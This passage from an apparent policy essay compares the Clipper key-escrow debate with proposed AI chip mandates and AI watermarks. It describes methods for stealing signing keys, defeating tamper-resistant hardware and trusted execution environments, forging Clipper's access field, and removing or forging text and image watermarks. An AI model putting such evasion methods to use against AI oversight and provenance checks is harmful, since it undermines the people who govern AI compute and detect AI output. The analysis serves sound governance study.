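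Salt Typhoon supports the concentration premise only in part, though critics of exceptional access often cite it as proof of their case. The hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the Federal Communications Commission's order *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A 2022 study for CISA had already warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, and Gallagher reports that the agency kept the study secret for four years. Even without CALEA, carriers would have had call records that hackers could steal. There was also no master key to the country's wiretaps, so the hackers had to break into one carrier after another.

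CALEA gave each carrier a system containing information about whom the government was watching, and the hackers went looking for that information. This is a smaller-scale example of the premise that concentrating sensitive material in one place makes it a target.

A 2026 breach at the FBI is a closer match for a central database. On 17 February the bureau began investigating unusual activity in a system that stored records of whom its targets had been communicating with. The intruders got in through a third party and exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Reports of a Chinese link remained unconfirmed. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also contained personal information about the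 subjects of investigations. These records did not include the content of calls, but foreign intelligence services could use them to work out which of their agents the FBI had noticed.

The government has also struggled to decide who must secure the wiretap systems that CALEA requires. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the Act requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. In November, under a new chairman, it rescinded the ruling, arguing that a law about wiretaps in one part of a network could not be used to set security practices in the rest of it, and that carriers had agreed to fix vulnerable equipment faster. The Senate bill that Starks describes would add only voluntary standards. The Salt Typhoon hackers reached some wiretap systems from elsewhere in the network, so securing only those systems would not have been enough.

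### The Juniper case

A thief may not need to steal the key. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes equipment for corporate and government networks, announced that someone had put unauthorised code into its products. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016) took the software apart and found that the code had replaced a constant in a random-number generator called Dual EC.

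Random numbers matter because devices use them to create encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual EC, which the NSA designed, uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers that satisfy a certain equation. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number, but there is no known practical way to work backwards and find the multiplier. The generator has two public points, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. In each round it computes

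output = x(sQ) and next s = x(sP),

where x means the first coordinate of the point. Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct the point sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next internal number, and anyone who knows it can predict all later output. Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the output's 32 bytes, so an eavesdropper had to try only 65,536 possibilities for the other two.

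In effect, d is a master key to every device that uses the same two points. Juniper chose its own Q in 2008 and has never explained how, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the matching d. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q, presumably with one whose d they had worked out. Juniper then distributed the altered software in official releases for about three years. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) confirmed the attack by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting its connections.

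Ordinary tests could not have exposed the swap, because the output looks equally random with either constant. If the product had not already contained such a mechanism, an intruder would have had to make much larger changes, with more risk of discovery. The design had the same structure as exceptional access, with a public value in every device and a secret that unlocked them all, but it was not exceptional access in the strict sense because no law required Juniper to use Dual EC.

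An AI chip that checks operating licences would contain the public key it uses to verify the licensor's signature. Someone who replaced that key during design or manufacture could license the chips without stealing the real signing key. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the circuitry, and he proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. An operating licence that relies on firmware would be more vulnerable, because manufacturers keep changing the firmware.

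### Microsoft's stolen signing key

A signing key can be as useful to a spy as a decryption key, even though it decrypts nothing. In 2023 a group linked to China used one stolen Microsoft key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with more than 500 individual accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. One victim was Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which could keep a register of chip locations under the Chip Security Act.

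The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys that year, after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it valid for business and government accounts too.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log available only with a premium licence, and alerted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which suggests they had lost their access. But cancelling the key could not recover the stolen emails. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key and, nine months later, still did not know.

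### What a thief could do with AI keys

Chips that carry out a mandate would depend on root keys, the secret keys from which a whole system's signatures or permissions derive their authority. They would also depend on servers and records. Each offers a thief something different:

| Target | What a thief could do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Sign altered firmware that removes a location check, disables chips or spies on their work | Replace the key and the firmware, and possibly some chips |
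| Attestation root key | Certify fake chips, so that a cheap computer could pass location checks | Issue new certificates and check them against a list of real chips |
| Licence-signing key | Write unlimited licences for smuggled chips | Switch to a new key, if the chips can accept one |
| Licence server | Block renewals, so that chips stop when their licences expire | Restore the server or deliver licences by another route |
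| Register of chip locations | Learn where the chips are and who has them | Nothing can make the list secret again |

The firmware-signing key is the most dangerous of these, because a thief could use it to sign false firmware that compromises secrecy and integrity as well as availability. The thief would still have to install that firmware on the chips. This is easy for a smuggler who wants to unlock his own machines, but attacking other people's chips would require breaking into their data centres or the manufacturer's update system.

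The attestation root key certifies that each chip's own key is genuine. A smuggler who stole this root key could create convincing identities for any number of chips without extracting a key from any of them. Landmark servers could catch the forged identities by checking every identity against the manufacturer's records, so the theft would be much less useful if those records were complete and the thief could not alter them.

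In Petrie's proposed design, the licence-signing key can only create permissions, so someone who stole it could not use it to turn chips off. Mass disabling would require a different attack, such as destroying the key or taking over the server that delivers licences. If the off-switch instead responded to a signed "off" command, one stolen key would be enough to disable chips en masse.

Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop working permanently. Keeping backups in several places would reduce that risk, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Replacing a stolen key could also be difficult, because a public key built into a chip's circuits stays there for the life of the chip. Microsoft, by contrast, could cancel its key by changing software on its own servers. A chip manufacturer could build in spare public keys, but it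 would have to plan for a theft before making the chips.

A mass shutdown would be easier to reverse than the theft of Clipper's keys, since most of the damage would end once the licences were restored. Unlocked chips fall between the two, because a new key might eventually stop them but could not erase a model that someone had already trained on them.

The register is the closest AI counterpart to the escrow databases, because a leak cannot be reversed. A foreign military could use a leaked copy to choose which data centres to bomb or sabotage, and a smuggling ring could use it to see which shipments officials had lost track of. Many large data centres are already public knowledge, so the copy would reveal most about small or deliberately secret ones. It would also go out of date as owners moved or replaced their chips.

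### Splitting the power to sign

The usual defence for a root key is quorum signing, which requires several keyholders to sign a licence before it is valid. For example, five organisations might each hold a separate key, and the chip would accept a licence only if at least three of them had signed it. Someone who stole one or two keys could not forge a licence with them.

If each keyholder has an independent 5% chance of compromise over some period, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is

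10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%.

The first term covers the ten ways of losing exactly three keys, the second covers the five ways of losing four, and the last covers the loss of all five. With a single keyholder, the risk would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

Requiring all five signatures would cut the risk of theft to about one in three million, but losing any key would then stop every chip. If each holder also had a 5% chance of losing its key, the chance of at least one loss would be about 23%. A rule of three out of five makes more sense than requiring all five because it still works after two keys are lost.

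The decrypt processor had to combine Clipper's split keys before police could use them. With a quorum, each keyholder signs separately and the chip checks the signatures, so the keys never have to be in the same place.

The calculation depends on the keyholders failing independently. If all five use the same signing software, a single flaw could expose every key. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds such a flaw. The total risk becomes

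1% + 99% × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%,

which is nearly ten times the earlier figure. Adding more keyholders with the same software could never bring it below 1%. Finding flaws is also getting cheaper: in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened test network, which had no active defenders, at a median cost of $168.

Different software would help, but the keyholders might still rely on the same information. If they all consult the same register to decide which chips qualify for a licence, someone who alters the register can get valid signatures from five honest organisations. A quorum would also not stop a Juniper-style attack that replaced the public keys inside the chip.

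The volume of licences causes another problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. No committee could review them, so the keys would have to be in automated systems that were always online. The licensor could keep a root key offline and use it to approve temporary working keys, but the chips would then have to check an extra signature.

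Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If ten keys covered 100,000 chips each, one theft would expose 100,000 chips instead of a million. If each key had an independent 5% risk of theft, the chance of losing at least one would rise to around 40%, and the average number of exposed chips would be the same as with a single key at 5% risk. But losing all the keys would be very unlikely, and each key would be less valuable to a thief.

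### Keys that manufacturers already guard

Supporters of chip mandates can reply that much of this danger exists anyway, because manufacturers already protect the keys behind their chips' security features. They have a strong incentive to be careful, since a company would lose customers if its firmware-signing key leaked.

This is a good reply for ping checks, which would use existing attestation keys, but a mandate would still give more people a reason to steal those keys. Today a forged attestation might deceive a cloud customer about the machine she is renting. Under a location mandate, it could also hide a shipment of smuggled chips, which might interest a foreign government with far more money than an ordinary criminal.

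Microsoft's example makes it hard to rely on commercial incentives alone. The company had strong reasons to guard its signing keys and much more experience doing so than a new licensing agency would have. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Good practice can greatly reduce the risk, provided someone checks whether the keyholder follows it.

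CNAS recommends that the government pay outsiders to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of current AI chips. That would be worthwhile, but a prize for attacking chips would not uncover failures like Microsoft's, which included an old key that nobody had retired and a theft that the company did not notice.

The reply is weaker when applied to an off-switch. Most AI chips have no operating licence today, so there is no key that could license them all and no server whose failure could stop them. The mandate would create both, along with a more complete register of chips than any one company has, since a manufacturer knows where it shipped its chips but may lose track of them after a resale.

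## Whether tamper-resistant hardware can carry a mandate

People guard a licensor's root key against thieves, but nobody guards an AI chip against its owner, who can take it apart and spend years looking for a weakness. If the owner is a smuggler, the chip has to enforce the rules against the person who holds it.

Mandates for key escrow and for safety mechanisms in AI chips both depend on hardware that its owner cannot easily read or change. A user who could alter the Clipper chip could have kept its strong cipher and removed the escrow. The owner of an AI chip might remove the check for an operating licence, or copy the key used to answer location pings onto another computer.

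### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance, in the broad sense, is the degree to which hardware withstands, or reveals, physical attempts to read or change it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes several kinds of protection, and Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe devices that illustrate three of them:

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware costs more to break than some attackers can afford, though not all. The US military coats chips with a glue that usually damages the silicon if anyone tries to remove it.
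- **Tamper-evident** hardware does not stop an attack, but an inspector can quickly tell that one has happened. To monitor a nuclear test ban, engineers put seismic sensors in a steel tube and set it in concrete down a drill hole. The sensors themselves would probably pick up any attempt to reach them.
- **Tamper-respondent** hardware reacts to an attack. Banks checked customers' PINs with a Visa security module, essentially a safe with a small computer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to its memory and erased the keys.

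None of these is tamper-proof, a term that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* reserves for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to break.

Researchers have suggested AI chips that disable themselves when they detect tampering. A chip could delete the key it needs to start up, or ignite a thin layer of reactive particles that destroys its circuits. But tamper sensors also give false alarms. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcards with a sensor for one common type of attack. The sensor gave so many false alarms when the cards powered up that their operating system stopped using it. If each AI chip gave one false alarm per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. Electronic sensors also need power, so a chip in a shipping crate might have no protection unless it came with a battery.

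### What Clipper's seal protected

The Clipper chip held three secrets: the classified Skipjack cipher, the chip's own device key, and the family key that every Clipper chip shared. A stolen device key would have endangered only the calls on one phone, but anyone who extracted the cipher, the family key and the method for making a LEAF could have built the rogue devices that Denning and Smid worried about, whose buyers would all have escaped escrow.

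The Clipper chip's manufacturer wrote the cipher and device key into it after fabrication by fusing tiny links, using a material that is hard to examine under a microscope. Oscillators on the surface made it harder to eavesdrop on the chip's electromagnetic signals. Anderson and Kuhn judged from published images that a determined team could still recover the secrets. They were also "reliably informed" that at least one American chipmaker had reverse engineered the chip shortly after its launch, but they named neither the company nor their source. Blaze's forged LEAF, the attack that discredited Clipper, did not require opening a chip.

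The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, so tamper-resistant hardware was no longer needed to keep it secret. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published their first analysis, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), the next day.

AI safety mechanisms don't need a secret algorithm, since a chip can check licences with a published method and a public key. But an owner who can read the design may be able to alter the circuit.

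### The warning from 1996

Ross Anderson, who later co-wrote the 1997 report on key recovery, and Markus Kuhn, also at Cambridge University, warned that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic". They could expose the circuits of a working smartcard with $30 of supplies from a pharmacy. Kuhn also broke a processor that a European signals agency had called the most secure on general sale. He needed an ordinary PC, about $300 of other equipment and less than three months in a student laboratory. Machines that can rewire a finished chip cost several million dollars, but pay-TV pirates could rent time on them.

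Anderson and Kuhn used a classification from IBM that divides attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Kuhn's attack needed only a clever outsider. They knew of no packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access except sensors for monitoring arms treaties. Nuclear weapons have armed guards even though they also have mechanisms to destroy their own codes. A senior official at a military agency told them that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a designer can at most impose cost and delay.

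The critical question in "Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note" is whether an attacker can get unsupervised access to the device. A service engineer could have defeated the Visa module by disabling its alarm on one visit and taking the keys on the next. Banks did not worry about this because they kept the modules under observation and controlled the visits. Those safeguards would not protect a device in a smuggler's data centre, where the attacker controls access.

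The warning could be out of date, because an AI chip is far more complex than a 1996 smartcard. Petrie notes that the smallest features of current AI chips are too fine for the most common rewiring tools to resolve. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that these tools and the microscopes used with them are getting cheaper. The best recent evidence comes from attacks on the processors that share a server with AI chips.

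### What fell in 2025 and 2026

Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A TEE can also provide evidence of which software it is running, which is called attestation. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that their data is private, a service called confidential computing.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed an attack that defeated TEEs on current hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that they placed a device on the connection between a processor and its memory to watch the encrypted traffic. The underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the traffic can reveal secrets. The results varied by manufacturer:

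- **Intel:** The team extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign false attestations for machines that had no protection at all.
- **AMD:** They extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. The processor had a new feature meant to stop earlier attacks of this type.
- **Nvidia:** They passed off an attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without any TEE protection.

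The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer whose company depends on the technology, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. It says that WireTap, a related attack disclosed a month earlier that targets older Intel systems, cost about the same and took under 45 minutes.

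Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only way to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan server processors.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the TEE.fail weakness in existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats that its technology's protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption with an update, so affected processors will probably have the weakness permanently. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix in new hardware.

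Experts disagree about how much these physical attacks matter. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, argues that they confirm the decision to leave physical tampering out of scope, because the design always relied on whoever hosts the machine not to tamper with it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, took the opposite view, that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

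AMD's position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, because a stranger cannot easily walk into a Google data centre and attach a device to a server. It does not help with an export mandate, where the suspected attacker is the person hosting the machine.

### How far this reaches Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected Intel, AMD or Arm processor in the same server. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that one of the company's goals for the H100 is to stop devices attached to memory connections from leaking data. But it leaves protection of the server's main memory to the processor makers, and Intel and AMD exclude this type of attack from their threat models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) confirms that Nvidia's system inherits the processors' security assumptions. It also says that Nvidia's own threat model excludes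 opening the chip package to probe the connections inside.

TEE.fail used a genuine attestation borrowed from another Nvidia chip and did not extract a key from one. Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, destroys its own copies and can revoke a chip's certificate. A borrowed attestation would not defeat a well-designed ping check, in which the landmark accepts only a fast reply signed with one particular chip's key. The attack is a bigger threat to mechanisms that rely on the server's main processor to attest to what the AI chip is doing.

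Since the disclosure, some TEE users have started to verify that their processors are in secure, known locations. This is sensible for cloud customers but circular as a defence for location checks, because officials would need to know where a chip was before they could trust the location it reported.

### The cost of unlocking a cluster

Someone who extracted the device key from a Clipper phone would have compromised one user. A smuggler needs thousands of AI chips that still work after the attack, so the cost per chip matters as much as the cost of finding a method. Suppose the smuggler already has *N* locked chips, each worth *V* if unlocked. Research costs *F*, each chip costs a further *c* to unlock, and a share *s* of the chips survives the process. The smuggler's gain is

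*N* × (*s* × *V* − *c*) − *F*.

For example, suppose 10,000 chips would each sell for $30,000 once unlocked, and the research costs $50 million. These prices are assumed only to show how the calculation works.

| | Every chip needs its own physical attack | One method or key works for all |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $50 million | $50 million |
| Further cost per chip | $20,000 | Close to zero |
| Chips that survive | 80% | 100% |
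| Resale value of working chips | $240 million | $300 million |
| Result | Loss of $10 million | Gain of about $250 million |
| Chips needed to break even | 12,500 | About 1,700 |

Research costs the attacker the same amount in both columns. In this example, the attack is very profitable if all the chips share a single weakness, but unprofitable if the defence forces the attacker to start again on each chip.

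A government, or someone working for one, may not need to make a profit. Petrie considers a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. After $50 million of research, it could spend $95,000 on each of 10,000 chips, more than three times the assumed resale price. So a lock that deters ordinary smugglers might not stop a buyer who wants the chips for military use.

The checking system determines whether a smuggler can use one extracted key for many chips. A system that checked only whether a reply came from some genuine chip would accept the same key from thousands of machines. If every chip has its own identity and officials keep a register, they would notice the duplicates and could revoke the key. The smuggler would then have to extract a key from every chip, as in the table's first column.

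Separate keys don't help if all the chips run the same flawed firmware. Rohlf (2024), a critic of these mechanisms, says that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, and that a general software flaw would make attacks very cheap. He also thinks the iPhone, which CNAS cites as a success, is a misleading comparison, because a government trying to escape an export ban would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. His point about spending is persuasive, but his conclusion that a mechanism must be "near perfect" to have long-term value seems too strong. In the example, the smuggler lost money even though he could unlock every chip that survived the process, because each attempt cost $20,000 and a fifth of them ruined the chip.

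Smugglers also have to keep the chips running, and if they refused updates that would repair the flaw, they would lose the manufacturer's other fixes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that new chip generations arrive about every two years, and attackers would have to start again if each one fixed the previous one's vulnerabilities. It also cites 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres, so modifying chips on an industrial scale is plausible.

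### Software, firmware and silicon

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides potential attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. No published test compares all three types of mechanism against these attackers, so the following ratings are rough judgements:

| Where the check runs | What the owner must do to defeat it | Commercial company | Well-funded smugglers | Nation state |
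|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Remove or edit a program | Works if the company has a reputation to protect | Fails | Fails |
| Firmware on the chip | Find a flaw, or extract a key | Probably holds | Doubtful, since one flaw may unlock every chip | Fails |
| Circuits throughout the chip | Alter many circuits in each chip without breaking it | Holds | May hold, but untested | Uncertain |

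Firmware's great advantage is that manufacturers can add it to existing chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours starting with firmware and adding tamper-evident seals and other physical protection to later chips. That order makes sense as long as governments don't assume the firmware stage is hard to tamper with. Ansari cites the H100's performance counters, which could record how much computing a chip does. They are cheap to adapt, but they were designed for debugging and owners can reach them through firmware, so he rates them as the weakest option against an adversary.

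Building the check into the silicon prevents the easy attack on firmware but makes mistakes harder to repair. Rohlf expects that a nation state with a large supply of chips could usually overcome hardware defences too. Petrie proposes thousands of separate circuits to make that slow and expensive, but nobody has built them yet.

### When inspections can make up the difference

Ansari argues that chip mechanisms should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than to prevent it entirely. Anderson and Kuhn reached a similar conclusion about treaty sensors. They thought designers could leave a device alone with a powerful opponent if the goal was only to detect tampering, the construction was massive and inspectors could make surprise visits. They recommended explosives and a guard for designers who needed to be nearly certain of protecting a secret key.

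Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If an owner has tampered with a share *f* of the chips in a large data centre, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 10% of the chips had been altered, inspecting a random sample of 30 would find at least one altered chip about 96% of the time, but the chance falls to 26% if only 1% had been altered. Random sampling therefore works best against the large-scale tampering that matters most, assuming that the seals reveal every attack and that the owner cannot replace them.

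Inspectors also need to be sure they are looking at the right chips. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried convincing labels, so an inspector should examine each chip's seal and also have the chip sign a fresh challenge.

With these precautions, even modest firmware could be good enough for a declared data centre in Malaysia whose owner has agreed to surprise inspections. It would be much less useful once the chips reached a hidden site in China, where the owner could work on them undisturbed and no inspector would see a broken seal.

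## Evasion by users: Clipper's access field and AI watermarks

The third premise of the exceptional access critique is that the people a mandate targets have the most reason to evade it, so it works mainly on people who were never a concern. For example, a smuggler who opens an AI chip to remove its lock is the kind of person the lock's designers had in mind. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that critics of Clipper made this objection almost at once, asking why criminals would use an encryption system that the government had announced it could decrypt.

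Users need a motive to evade a mechanism, and evasion also has to be easy, or at least easy once someone has worked out how to do it. Clipper and AI watermarks provide evidence on both points.

### Forging the LEAF

A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a LEAF, the field that carried the session key to the police. The chip did not have the sender's device key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key was genuine and relied on the field's 16-bit checksum.

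The NSA gave Matt Blaze prototypes of a related product, a card for encrypting email and files on a PC. It was easier to study than a Clipper phone because his software could send data straight to the chip. Blaze (1994) reports in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and a valid LEAF with a single bit changed. But the 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. When a chip decrypts a random 128-bit string, the bits in the checksum's position are also random, so about one string in 65,536 passes. Blaze generated random strings and tested them on his own card until it accepted one, which a sender could do before transmitting anything.

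The receiving device would accept the same string, and both parties would have strong encryption without usable escrow. A wiretapper would see a correct checksum, but the device identifier and session key in the string would be random numbers. The police might discover this only when they asked the escrow agents for the device's key, because no device with that identifier would exist.

Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so the average search took

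65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

Sixty cards working together could find a usable forged LEAF in under 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used forged LEAFs and otherwise worked just like the approved version. The 42 minutes one card needs hardly matters for a stored file and may be tolerable for an email, but nobody would wait that long for a phone call to connect. Callers could not do the search in advance either, because their devices agreed on a new session key for each call.

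NIST (1994) replied in June that the designers had understood this attack from the start and accepted that a user willing to spend enough time could defeat the access feature. It argued that the attack was too slow for telephones, that the production cards would have extra safeguards, and that Clipper calls were still secure against everyone else. It quoted a search time of 28 minutes from Blaze's May 1994 draft, but the August version gives 42 minutes.

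The weak checksum was a compromise. Equipment makers had opposed having one, because a transmission error in the LEAF could stop a call from connecting, and they agreed only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the device identifier took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The identifier had been 25 bits in early designs but grew by seven to allow for several chip manufacturers. If those seven bits had gone to the checksum, the average search on one card would have taken 128 times as long, or about 3.7 days.

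Blaze suggested a better fix that would keep the LEAF at 128 bits. The LEAF could omit 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which the police would find by trial in a few seconds, to make room for a 32-bit checksum. A forger with one card would then need about five years on average. The flaw was therefore repairable, but Markoff (1994) reported in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* that Blaze told the *New York Times* a repair might mean starting the design again.

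### Easier ways around escrow

A longer checksum would not have stopped two people who both wanted to avoid escrow. The receiver's card could generate a LEAF and accept it, so the sender never had to transmit one. The two could also encrypt their messages with another cipher before Clipper encrypted them again. Police with a valid court order and both halves of the device key would then remove Clipper's layer and find more ciphertext. Blaze saw little point in double encryption, since anyone who already has a strong cipher doesn't need Clipper's. But it does make the call look compliant until police obtain the keys.

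NIST said that evaders would probably choose simpler options, namely double encryption and phones without escrow. That is a fair defence of the 16-bit checksum, but it was an odd way to defend Clipper because NIST was conceding most of what the critics said.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who doubted that Clipper would work, told Markoff that officials were counting on most criminals and terrorists not to take the trouble to evade it. His example was Oliver North, the Reagan aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who was intelligent and careful about security but ignored the backup tapes of his own email, which investigators later obtained.

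That bet looks better in hindsight than critics might expect. According to the annual wiretap report that Blaze cites in his 2011 retrospective, police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence, even though the United States had relaxed its export controls on strong encryption a decade earlier. The figure leaves out criminals who avoided the phone, and it predates popular messaging apps that encrypt everything by default. But it suggests that most targets won't make even a small effort to evade.

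The counterargument is that a mandate can't depend on users not bothering to evade it once one person has made a tool that others can download for free. In his 1994 paper, Blaze predicted that someone would write a software patch to defeat escrow and that others would install it without any special skill, as had happened with pirate cable-TV decoders and copy-protected software.

### How a text watermark works

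A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and then picks one partly at random. A text watermark makes use of that random choice. The easiest design to follow is an early one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). With words in place of tokens, and half the vocabulary favoured, it works like this:

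1. The generator combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured. A different previous word gives a different half.
2. It slightly raises the probability of the favoured words. If several words would fit, it leans towards a favoured one. If only one word makes sense, it normally uses that word anyway.
3. A detector with the same key works out which words were favoured at each position and counts how many of them the text contains.

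A person who writes 200 words without the key will use about 100 favoured ones by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.07, so the detector's score is

*z* = (favoured words − 100) ÷ 7.07.

A text with 130 favoured words scores 4.2, which an unmarked text would reach only about once in 70,000 times. A text with 112 scores 1.7, which an unmarked text would reach about once in 20 times. A university that treated 1.7 as proof would therefore wrongly accuse about 5% of its honest students. The threshold has to be high to avoid this, and an evader only has to bring a text's score below it.

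Suppose someone edits the text that scored 4.2. Replacing a word makes the result at that position random, and usually at the next position too, because the next word's favoured list depended on the replaced word. If the editor replaces 60 non-adjacent words, 120 of the 200 positions become random. The surplus of favoured words falls from 30 to about 12, which lowers the score to 1.7.

Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. An 800-word text with the same 65% share of favoured words starts with a score of 8.5, and editing the same proportion of it lowers the score only to about 3.4.

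Newer systems don't need a favoured list. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The key and the last few words decide between suitable words, in place of a random number. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards. When Google tried the method on some of Gemini's traffic, it found no significant difference in users' ratings.

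The newer method still depends on the model having some freedom in its choice of words, so it is weak in short passages, factual statements and code. A text that Claude has only proofread may carry too little signal to detect. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark but replacing every word will. Detecting the watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and failing to detect it doesn't show that a human wrote the text.

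### Images and signed metadata

An image watermark usually changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. Some systems add the pattern to a finished picture. Others put it into the random noise from which an image model starts, so it affects the picture's composition.

Signed metadata is a digitally signed note, attached to a file, that names the system that made the file. Camera makers and AI companies share a standard for it called C2PA. Changing the note invalidates the signature, but anyone can make a copy without the note by taking a screenshot. A good watermark survives the screenshot, though it can be easier to counterfeit than a signature.

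### Removing and forging watermarks

Researchers had broken many of the early text watermarking schemes by 2024. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried watermarked models and learned enough about the hidden rules to remove or forge the mark, each with a success rate above 80%. The queries cost less than $50.

Attacks published in 2025 needed less information than earlier ones or left cleaner images. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on seven image watermarks without access to the detectors or knowledge of how each scheme worked. Detectors then found even the most durable watermark in only 43% of images. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) won a public contest to remove image watermarks, removing 95.7% of them with little visible damage.

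*RLCracker* (2025) trained a small language model on just 100 short samples to rewrite watermarked text. The model then removed one early scheme's watermark from 98.5% of texts about 1,500 tokens long while largely preserving their meaning. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, succeeded on 6.75%. This fits Blaze's prediction about patches, because once someone has done the difficult part of training the small model, everyone else can just run it.

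An attacker can also forge a watermark to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. A government could do this to discredit a picture of its police beating a protester. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025) showed, for two noise-based watermarking schemes, that an attacker with a single watermarked picture and an unrelated image model could copy the watermark onto other images.

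Most of these experiments used published research schemes. A company's secret system may resist attack better, but that is not a safe assumption, because UnMarker did not require knowledge of the scheme.

### Why no watermark can be permanent

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without noticeably damaging the output. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text or image is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes could lead from any good response to almost any other.

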